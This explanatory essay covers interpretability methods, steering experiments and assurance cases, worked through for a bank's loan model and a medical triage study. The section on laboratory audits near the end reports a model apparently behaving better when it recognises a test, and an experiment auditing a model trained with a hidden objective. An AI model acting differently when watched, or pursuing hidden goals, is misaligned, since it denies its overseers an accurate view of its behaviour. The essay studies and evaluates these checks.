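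Parts of the computation remain unexplained. The replacement doesn't match the original model exactly, so the graph includes error terms for the differences. The graph also takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model connected one part of the letter with another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that their replacement matched the original model's output in about half of cases. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly far shorter than a loan file, though later tools may do better.

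Suppose a graph for the refused applicant traces 1.3 of the 2.2 log-odds to features about the debt and leaves 0.9 to error terms. That would be evidence that the debt contributed, but it wouldn't rule out grammar, whose effect could be in the error terms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

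Internal methods can also check a model's written reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate activations at each layer into words as the model writes its chain of thought. They then train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful, and report that the method works across different datasets and types of model. But someone has to decide which training examples are faithful, so the classifier can be no more reliable than the test used to label them. The bank would also need its supplier's help to run the method, as with most internal methods.

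## Whether understanding a model lets people correct it

Suppose the bank discovers that its model keeps counting debts that have ended. The bank could add a line to the model's instructions, but that could make other recommendations worse. Many interpretability researchers hope to do better by finding where in the model a fault arises and changing only that part. They have often found relevant information in a model's activations, but have had much less success using it to correct errors.

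### Ways to read and change activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model. The bank would collect files with and without a closed debt, record the activations at one layer for each file, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability.

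A sparse autoencoder also reads activations, but it needs no labelled training examples. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "loan repaid". To change the model's behaviour, they set a feature to a chosen value, rebuild the activation vector and put it back into the model.

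Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The bank could run the model on a file with an open debt and on the same file with the debt closed, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the recommendation changes from refusal to approval, those activations matter to the decision. This helps locate a fault, but it can't fix decisions on new applications, because it needs a corrected file to copy from.

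Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A common way to find v is to subtract one group's average activations from another's. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two. The average is (4, 1) for files in which the model rightly ignores a closed debt and (1, 5) for files in which it wrongly counts one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8). With α = 5, steering moves a file at (1, 5) to (4, 1), as intended. But it also moves a file already at (4, 1) to (7, −3), where the model may behave unpredictably.

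A concept bottleneck has to be built into the model from the start. The model computes a value between 0 and 1 for each of many named concepts, and later steps use those values. A person can read the value for "debt closed" and overwrite it. This only helps if the later steps depend on the concepts and don't get the same information some other way.

### Four methods on missed hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods could correct dangerous errors in medical triage. It used 400 short cases, of which a physician wrote 200 and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard requiring action, such as a drug interaction or a child's overdose, and that the other 256 were benign.

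Basu and colleagues gave the cases to two small models. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which has a bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts, caught 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hazard above a random benign case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They concluded that Qwen's activations contained nearly all the information it needed, but that its answers often didn't reflect it.

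They then tried to turn that knowledge into better answers.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching direction, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
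| Random vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept results cover only the physician-written hazards. The listed setting switched off the hazard concepts, which should make a model miss more hazards, and switching off random concepts corrected the model about as well. The corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model in general. About 99.9% of Steerling's concept values were below 0.01, so the concepts probably contributed little to its answers.

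The patching experiment added the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards at layer 22, rather than copying activations from one run to another. The steering vector used the same formula at layer 23, so it isn't surprising that the two methods gave similar results.

### The break-even condition and the benign cases

Correction reduces errors only if c × e > f × (1 − e), where e is the error rate, c is the share of errors corrected and f is the share of right answers made wrong. Qwen missed 55% of the hazards. The strongest steering vector corrected 24% of these errors and made 6% of the right answers wrong, so c × e is about 13% and f × (1 − e) is about 3%. This meets the condition, and the number of hazards caught rose from 65 to 80. Concept steering fails the condition, since it reduced the number caught from 47 to 39.

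The steering vector passes partly because Qwen missed so many hazards. With the same c and f, steering would break even on a model that missed about 20% of hazards. On a model that missed 100 of 1,000 hazards, it would correct about 24 of those misses and spoil about 55 of the 900 correct answers.

A triage model also has to avoid false alarms on benign cases, and Basu and colleagues report no steering results for those. Without steering, Qwen cleared 216 of the 256 benign cases and raised false alarms on the other 40. A vector that makes the model more likely to recommend urgent action on hazards will probably do the same on some benign messages. Steering detected a net 15 more hazards, so it would increase total errors if it added more than 15 false alarms, about 7% of the cases Qwen had cleared.

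A hospital would have even less room for false alarms, because only 12 of the 200 real messages (6%) contained a hazard. About 60 of 1,000 such messages would contain one, and steering would catch about 6 more of these if it worked as well as it did in the study. If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed hazard, 7 additional false alarms among the other 940 messages would outweigh that benefit. If missing a hazard does 20 times as much harm, the hospital could accept about 125 additional false alarms. Either way, it would need to know how many false alarms steering adds, which the study does not report.

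### What the probe may have recognised

The probe's AUROC of 0.982 may partly reflect who wrote each case. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe that detected only who wrote a case, and labelled everything from the physician a hazard, would correctly classify 92% of hazards and 73% of benign cases. The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of these two rates, here about 0.83. Basu and colleagues trained the probe on all 400 cases and don't report its AUROC separately for each source.

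The overall AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misordered about 1.8% of all pairs of a hazard and a benign case. The physician wrote both cases in 24% of all pairs. Even if every mistake fell within that group, the probe would have ordered about 92% of the group correctly, so it must have recognised more than the source. Pairs of real messages make up only 6% of the total, and for them the same calculation shows only that at least about 70% were ordered correctly. The probe might therefore be much worse on the messages that a hospital would receive.

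The probe also reached 0.964 at the earliest layer tested, before the model had done much processing. This suggests that the words in a case are almost enough to classify it. If so, the probe may have learned from the physicians' labels which words go with hazards, whether or not Qwen itself had identified a case as dangerous. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that researchers should be careful about what they infer from the presence of information in a network.

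The reported gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action is also too large, because it is an AUROC minus the share of hazards that Qwen caught, which is a different measure. Qwen caught 45% of hazards and cleared 84% of benign cases, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Comparing AUROCs gives a gap of about 33 points.

### Keywords, controls and a dense autoencoder

Qwen was scored as catching a hazard if its answer matched a list of keywords, which covered "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list, the number of hazards counted as caught rose from 65 to 105, which eliminated about half of the 79 misses. Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, where a sensible answer might contain no urgent phrase.

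Basu and colleagues reply that the list treated steered and unsteered answers alike, so it didn't bias the estimated effect of steering. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because they built the steering vector from the difference between cases the list counted as caught and cases it counted as missed, so the vector may have changed how Qwen phrased some answers rather than whether it noticed the danger. They also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they had used to build it, which tends to overstate the effect.

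At strength 1, a random vector changed about as many answers as the steering vector did. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with either vector, because the researchers sampled the original answers at temperature 1 but always chose the most likely token when they steered. At strength 5, a random vector corrected 3 misses and spoiled 9 hits, a net loss of 6, while the steering vector had a net gain of 10. So the steering vector's direction probably matters at high strength. However, the study's best result, at strength 10, has no matching control because the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength.

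The sparse autoencoder wasn't a fair test of that method. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, which is not very sparse, and the researchers trained it on fewer than four activations per feature. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, so many that some could easily reflect who wrote the case. Changing the features never altered a verdict, even when the researchers chose them at random, which is odd. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a technical fault could also have produced this result. They don't report a check that would rule one out, such as steering a behaviour known to respond.

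### A larger test on medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) did include such a check. Liu used the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and focused on those that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, a modest improvement on the 66.7% that always guessing the more common type would score.

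None of 29 steering configurations reliably raised accuracy. Vectors aimed at a particular type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), and a vector for wrong answers in general lowered it by 12.1 points. The same code changed how often the model refused requests, so the failure to raise accuracy wasn't simply a bug.

Liu hypothesises that the direction for these failures overlaps with directions the model needs for its ordinary reasoning, so pushing along it disturbs good reasoning as well as bad. About 88% of the direction was common to all types of wrong answer, whereas the direction for refusing requests was almost entirely separate. The hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two behaviours.

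A small network that learned a different adjustment for each activation did better, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 right ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. Running the model ten times and taking the most common answer gained 7.4 points. That takes ten times as much computing, but the bank could do it without access to the model's activations.

Liu also cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that where a model stores a fact didn't predict where editing that fact would succeed. This result and Liu's own cast more doubt on the idea of precise repairs than the triage study does, because they don't depend on one awkward dataset.

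### Steering against plain instructions

Steering works better when the aim is to change a model's style or topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. It tested most methods on both detecting a concept in a text and making the model include the concept in its answers. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

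| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model express it. A probe can use any signal that correlates with the concept, even one that has no effect on the output. For example, a probe for closed debts might rely on the phrase "final payment", and strengthening the model's representation of that phrase wouldn't necessarily make the model leave the debt out of its calculation. Even counting words, without looking inside the model, gave an AUROC of 0.914 for detection.

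In a reply to *AxBench*, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, based on tests of one of the same Gemma models with labels from Stack Exchange forums. Part of the disagreement is about labels. *AxBench* acknowledges that poor automatic labels for features account for some of the autoencoders' low scores, since a mislabeled vector can't produce the concept its label names.

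A newer benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports prompting more broadly. It compared 23 methods, again on two Gemma models, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects overall. One of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but degraded the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Steering often still worked on requests in other languages, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

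Steering has an advantage over prompting because its strength is a number that someone can increase gradually, and at high strength it can push a concept further than a prompt can. This would be useful if the bank wanted plainer letters, but it is less useful for errors about closed debts, because a stronger push in the same direction doesn't help the model distinguish a closed debt from an open one.

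### Side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that steering can work and that it rarely changes only one thing. The researchers built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in three open models. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. Random vectors had almost no effect.

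Each successful vector also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and the largest were over a point in one model. Some side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A bank that steered a model towards more cautious recommendations could therefore make it read bank statements less carefully.

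Ong and colleagues found that the similarity in direction between a new steering vector and one for a safety behaviour explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Engineers often check this similarity and are reassured when it is low. Ong and colleagues' own method used unsteered text to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and it was right in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged. The method could help the bank decide what to test first, but it is wrong too often to replace the tests.

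Narrow targets seem more promising. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to stop models from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, in their code. The autoencoders offered the best available trade-off between preventing this and preserving the models' other abilities. The behaviour was easy to recognise, and the models were always supposed to avoid it. A lending error is harder to correct because counting a debt is wrong only in some files.

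### A probe as an alarm

A person might correct errors that steering can't. Basu and colleagues propose using their probe as a separate safety monitor that sends suspicious cases to a human reviewer. The probe only reads activations, so it doesn't damage good answers as steering does.

The alarm's usefulness depends on which AUROC applies. Suppose its scores for hazards and benign messages follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital wants it to catch 90% of hazards. With an AUROC of 0.982, it would flag about 5% of benign messages. If 60 of 1,000 messages were hazards, nurses would review 54 hazards and about 43 false alarms instead of all 1,000 messages. With an AUROC of 0.70, the lowest value the study's figures allow for real messages, the alarm would flag about 70% of benign messages, and nurses would review more than 700 of the 1,000.

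Liu tested a different kind of probe, one that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out development data but fell to 0.610 on the exam's test questions. At 0.610, the probe would have to flag about 80% of right answers to catch 90% of wrong ones. It was still somewhat useful for choosing which answers to withhold. When the model withheld the 40% that the probe rated least likely to be right, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

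Two other signals did about as well as the probe or better, and the bank could get both from a rented model. Asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.635 on the test questions, although the changed prompt also made its answers less accurate. Agreement among ten runs reached 0.804, compared with the probe's 0.716 before the final test, but takes ten times as much computing.

Sometimes the model's own text is enough to reveal an error. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined decisions about cancer treatment and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning named the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. If the supplier releases the reasoning, a program could look for such mismatches without a probe. A reviewer would still have to read the flagged cases, because a model may name the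 right step only as one option among several.

The hazard probe therefore has to outperform simpler alarms. A hospital with 400 labelled messages could train a classifier on the words alone and compare it with the probe on new messages. If the word classifier caught nearly as many hazards, the hospital would have an alarm that its staff could read and that would keep working when the model changed. The probe would need retraining after every update, since its weights fit the activations of one version of the model.

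### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge work on interpretability partly by the actions it enables. They call work actionable if what it reveals about a model leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability itself. The decision could be to edit the model or to stop trusting it on a certain kind of file. If an internal method showed that a gap in employment had led to a refusal, and the bank changed the reasons in its letter accordingly, that would count too.

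Orgad and colleagues rate work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well someone has tested it. The triage alarm is fairly precise but untested, because no nurse has used it. In a robotics example they cite, Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find harmful training demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small part of the field.

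Orgad and colleagues' most useful demand is that researchers compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). Researchers often compare these methods with one another instead, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They also ask whether a result carries over to other models. Most of the steering methods in *AxBench* would fail the comparison with prompting, and the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured would count against many vectors that do change their target.

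There are reasonable objections. The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't expect every paper to have an immediate application. Others think only safety applications matter, and that better performance may even be unwelcome because the same insight could make dangerous systems more capable. This dispute matters less to a bank or hospital, which has to justify one particular use and can't rely on a model this year just because a promising idea may deserve funding.

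The standard could also be too narrow if people took "action" to mean only correction by steering. Basu and colleagues tested only changes made while a model runs, and they suggest that retraining guided by a probe might succeed where steering failed. The results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also don't settle what would happen in much larger ones. But someone who claims that understanding a model will allow people to fix it should have to show a fix. Basu and colleagues want regulators to ask for such evidence instead of assuming that a transparent model can be corrected.

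If its supplier cooperated, the bank could test for itself whether a new instruction or a steering vector better corrects the closed-debt error. Suppose the model wrongly counts a closed debt in 40 of 1,000 test files. A new line in the instructions corrects 28 of these but introduces errors in 5 other files, while a steering vector corrects 32 but introduces errors in 14. The bank should use the instruction, because it leaves 17 wrong files and the vector leaves 22. If the vector instead left fewer wrong files in a test on files that nobody had used to build it, the bank would have a good reason to ask for access to the model's activations in its next contract.

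## An assurance argument, premise by premise

A test showing that a new instruction works better than a steering vector answers one question about one fault. Before the bank relies on its model, it also needs evidence about the model's reasons and other errors, the loan officers and the supplier, and an argument connecting that evidence to the decision to use the model. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write such arguments as assurance cases, which are called safety cases when the main claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965.

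### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows an assurance case as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation's six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The model overlooks a documented debt in fewer than 1% of applications |
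| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of the test on 3,000 past applications |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about each type of error |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Personal loans under €20,000 |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Next year's applicants will resemble last year's |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the bank chose 1% as the limit |

Solid arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows link it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows can't form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the bank has yet to argue for. A claim's context also applies to everything beneath it, so if the top claim concerns personal loans under €20,000, a test on mortgages can't support any part of the argument without further explanation.

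When several claims support another, the diagram means that if all of them are true, the claim above is true too. A reader can check this by trying to imagine a case where the lower claims are true and the upper one is false. Suppose the bank supports "Officers catch the model's errors" with "Officers see the model's reasons" and "Officers can open the documents". An officer with two minutes per file could see the reasons and be able to open the documents but still catch nothing, so the argument has a gap. SCSC stresses that using the notation doesn't establish the truth of an argument.

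### A pattern for interpretability

A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide one whose top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three groups of claims support it:

- The method gives the right type of explanation, and the explanation is faithful enough to the model.
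- People get the explanation at the right time and in the right setting, and the right people get it.
- The format suits those people.

The right type depends on the purpose. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards with one that can't allow any accident and may need a model whose behaviour people can predict. The bank needs explanations of single decisions for its refusal letters. To predict how the model will treat wages in a foreign currency, the bank would need to know something about the model in general.

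Ward and Habli also warn that an explanation can match a model closely and still mislead. It may not capture causes, a small change to the input may produce a different explanation, and several different explanations may match equally well. Suppose one explanation attributes refusals to debt payments and another to low account balances. Debt payments lower balances, so both could predict the model's recommendations almost perfectly, but the facts a refused applicant would have to dispute depend on which explanation the bank gives. The bank therefore has to test both whether the explanation predicts the recommendation and whether changing the debt payments changes it.

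### Why the retinal example is hard to copy

Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with a 2018 DeepMind system that reads eye scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues in the retina. Another uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Retinal specialists also identify the tissues before they diagnose, so the map fits the way they usually work.

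The pattern is fairly easy to fill in. The method is the visible two-step structure, the audience is the specialists, the setting is the clinic, and specialists get the map with each diagnosis. Ward and Habli count the method as faithful by definition, because the system works in these two steps. A specialist can compare the map with the scan and may notice if the first network mislabelled some fluid. But the specialist can't see why the second network turned a correct map into an urgent referral, since neither network is interpretable. The example also doesn't measure how many errors specialists catch this way.

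The map is useful because the second network has no other source of information about the eye. A language model has no equivalent intermediate step. Its activations are unlabeled, and although its chain of thought is readable, the model can still draw directly on the applicant's documents when it writes its recommendation.

The bank could take a middle course by having the model copy the facts into a form in one run and make a recommendation from the form alone in another. The officer could check each entry, as with a form for a scorecard. The letter's grammar could no longer affect the recommendation unless the model copied sentences from the letter. But the officer still wouldn't know how the model weighed the entries.

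### The claims that the pattern lacks

Even if every claim in the pattern is true of the bank's model, so that the officer gets a faithful explanation in a familiar format before deciding, the bank could still make bad decisions. Officers might accept wrong recommendations anyway, their corrections might do more harm than good, or the supplier might replace the model in March. Ward and Habli designed the pattern to fit inside a wider assurance case, so the bank has to add claims about these problems there, along with a claim about how often the model makes serious errors.

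The bank's top claim might be that *the model is fit to recommend decisions on personal loans under €20,000 to the loan officer who makes them*. The context would specify the model version, the instructions, the lending policy and the time officers have for each file. Eight claims would support the top claim.

| Claim | Who demands it | Best present evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors are rare enough | Regulators and the bank | Reviewed tests on past files, with an upper bound of about 3/n if there are no errors | Enough recent files, reviewed by people who would recognise an error |
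| Explanations cover individual decisions | Applicants and regulators | Results of editing one applicant's file and rerunning the model | A practical way to test many facts in combination |
| Explanations are faithful | Applicants and regulators | Paired-file tests, which have revealed influences that models' reasons omit | A test that can show that nothing important is left out |
| The right people get them in time | Officers and applicants | Records of when officers and applicants receive reasons | Measurements of what officers read under a normal workload |
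| The format suits the reader | Officers and applicants | Spitzer and colleagues' experiment on formats for radiologists | Similar experiments with loan officers and refused applicants |
| Officers notice errors | Regulators and the bank | Kim and colleagues' finding that links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers | Catch rates for officers when errors are rare |
| Corrections work without worse side effects | Officers and the bank | The triage study, where steering recovered some missed hazards | The number of false alarms that steering added, and tests on larger models |
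| The evidence survives an update | Regulators and the bank | Comparisons of old and new versions on the same files | Notice from the supplier and time to run both versions |

The claims about timing and format are the easiest to support, because the bank can design its own screens and letters and observe how officers use them. The claim about faithfulness is much harder to support, because paired-file tests can only detect the influence of factors that someone thought to vary.

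Even good evidence for each claim gives weaker support for the conclusion. If p(i) is the bank's confidence in claim i, its confidence that all the claims are true together is at least

1 − Σ(1 − p(i))

If the bank has 95% confidence in each of eight claims, its confidence that all eight are true could be as low as 60%. If the claims are independent, the figure is about 66%. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, however the claims are related, the bank would need about 99.4% confidence in each. It has no basis for such figures, because nobody has measured, for instance, how many errors its officers catch. The calculation is still a reason to rely on fewer claims. If the bank used the model only to find documents, it wouldn't have to show that the model's reasons for refusing people were faithful.

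### Five tiers of evidence about explanations

Sanchez and Yu propose a stricter way to judge the methods behind such explanations. They grade a method as robust, partial or unaddressed on five tiers, whose initials spell TRUST:

1. Task-Aligned PDR Foundations, where PDR stands for predictive, descriptive and relevant. The model predicts well, including for important subgroups. The method describes what the model did, and the result helps a particular person with a particular task.
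2. Rigorous Epistemic Grounding. Independent experts have checked the method's output, ideally without knowing which examples are genuine, and the checking takes a realistic amount of their time.
3. Unifying Semantic Understanding. Similar inputs get similar explanations, and different readers understand them the same way. A loan officer might take "income" to mean income before tax while an applicant takes it to mean income after tax.
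4. Scope Transferability. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where researchers already know the right explanation.
5. Targeted Prospective Validation. People act on what the method tells them, and a new experiment or trial confirms that the action has the expected benefit.

Iterative random forests, the best-graded method, combines many decision trees to find which inputs act together. Sanchez and Yu grade it robust on tiers 1, 3 and 5, but it isn't for language models. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations it suggested. That is encouraging, but with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 28% to 99%. In a study of fruit flies, published experiments already supported 16 of the 20 interactions it suggested, which is good evidence for the method but isn't a prospective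 test.

None of the three methods that involve language models gets a robust grade on any of the first four tiers. Contextual Decomposition for Transformers (CD-T) traces which parts of a model contribute to its output. Researchers applied it to BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to read pathology reports and grade prostate cancer. Urologists found that the highlighted words included relevant diagnostic criteria. But the method identifies a route through the model's attention mechanism, not a clinical reason. CD-T gets a partial grade on tiers 1 to 4 and hasn't led to any tested action.

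The Spectral Explainer (SPEX) hides many combinations of words and identifies which words matter together. It could suit the bank, because it needs no access to the model's weights and could reveal that a debt and missed payments each suffice for refusal. A later version needs about a tenth as many model calls. But the combinations are hard to read, and researchers compared them with a list of words that people had marked as relevant. Such a list can't confirm that two words matter only together. Sanchez and Yu grade SPEX as partial on tiers 1, 2 and 4, and as unaddressed on the other two.

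Generative Causal Testing is robust on tier 5, but it explains brain regions, not loan decisions. Researchers use a language model to predict brain activity, summarise what seems to activate a region, and write a story designed to activate it. They then scan people to test whether the story works as predicted. The method is only partial on tier 1 because the summary can be oversimplified or hallucinated. A method can evidently reach the top tier without fully meeting the requirements of the bottom one. A bank couldn't accept this, because a refusal letter has to be accurate even if it leads to useful action.

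The grades need independent checking. Yu co-authored the main papers behind all four methods. Sanchez and Yu acknowledge that iterative random forests inspired the framework's principles, so it isn't surprising that this method did best. They describe the other three assessments as brief demonstrations. However, they gave Yu's language-model methods mostly partial grades, which suggests that they weren't simply promoting those methods.

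By these standards, editing a loan file and rerunning the model would probably earn a partial grade on tier 1. The test accurately shows how the model responds to the edit, but may miss other influences. The bank could work on tier 3 by repeating the runs. Arcuschin and colleagues' check with planted biases counts towards tier 4, since the researchers knew the right answers. Tier 5 would require evidence that letters based on such tests help wrongly refused applicants get the decision corrected.

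### Working without the weights

Banks and hospitals that rent a model seldom have access to its weights, but they can test most of the claims in the table without them. They can measure error rates, formats, officers' reliance on the model and the effects of new instructions. They need the weights mainly to trace causes inside the model, monitor its activations and steer it.

The bank could ask the supplier to do this work. A GSN argument can be split into modules, so the supplier could write the part about the model's internal workings and the bank could refer to it. The supplier's claims would have to cover the bank's task. A claim that its probe detects errors in general finance questions, for example, wouldn't support a claim about six months of bank statements. The bank could provide invented loan files for the supplier to test the probe on, and an independent auditor could check the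 results under a confidentiality agreement.

The bank could instead run a model whose weights are public. It would then have full access and could decide when to change versions, but it would also have to host the model, protect it and fix any faults discovered later itself. Even with full access, the bank might not understand how the model works. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

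### When the supplier replaces the model

If the bank names the model version in the context of its top claim, updating the model calls into question the whole argument supporting that claim. Evidence that officers prefer links to documents will probably still hold, but a test of why the old version refused people is weak evidence about the new one.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a pattern for this situation, with the top claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The owner supports this claim by following a formal change procedure, showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version, keeping monitored indicators within preset limits, and recording who approved the new case.

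The comparison with the previous version is too lenient if the sample is small. Suppose the old version gets 1% of files wrong and the new one gets 2% wrong. With separate samples of 500 files, a standard test would miss this doubling about three times in four, and the bank would report no significant decline. The bank should instead set the largest decline it will accept, and approve an update only if the data rule out a larger one. Lee and colleagues use this approach, known as non-inferiority testing, elsewhere in their paper.

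Running both versions on the same files makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 3,000 files the new version makes 12 errors that the old one didn't, and corrects 10 that the old one made. The error rate rises by 0.07 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.37. If the bank had set its limit at a rise of half a percentage point, the update would pass. But a rise of that size would mean 50 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications, so the bank has to justify the limit as well as the test.

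All this takes time, and the supplier controls how much time the bank has. The bank's contract should therefore secure notice of changes and a period in which the old and new versions are both available. If the supplier withdrew the old version overnight, officers would have to decide without a model until the new one passed.

### What laboratories' audits can contribute

The companies that build models do have the weights, and since 2025 some have used internal evidence when they assess a new model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers found internal features that seemed to represent the model's recognition that a scenario was artificial. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its ordinary test results may have made it look somewhat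 better behaved than it is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports monitoring the model's chain of thought for signs of deception, but this evidence comes from intermediate text rather than activations.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how well such audits work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Access clearly helped, but four teams are too few to show how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model and how much from reading the training data.

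These audits can't establish that a model is fit for lending. They test mainly for deception, sabotage and dangerous capabilities, and a model with no hidden objective may still count a debt that ended in March. The laboratory also tests the model without the bank's instructions, documents or officers. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced models on similar grounds. In their view, these cases rest mostly on the developer having found no serious problem at release, whereas aircraft engineers also rely on careful decisions throughout design and use. For them, a safety case concerns a given application in a given environment.

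A laboratory's audit could support one assumption in the bank's case, that the model behaves the same way on test files as on live ones. The bank would still need to know whether the audit covered anything like a loan application and whether it examined the version the bank rents.

### Confirmation bias and false confidence

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, later described contractors producing a large amount of paperwork that declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. In his speech, he listed assuming beforehand that the aircraft was safe and getting too little input from operators among the faults, and called the result "paper safety"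 (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

Review may not remove confirmation bias from safety cases. A critic in a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* argues that reviewers share the bias of the people who write the cases, and prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the objection credible, and acknowledge in *Safety Cases* that very little research has examined whether the method works at all.

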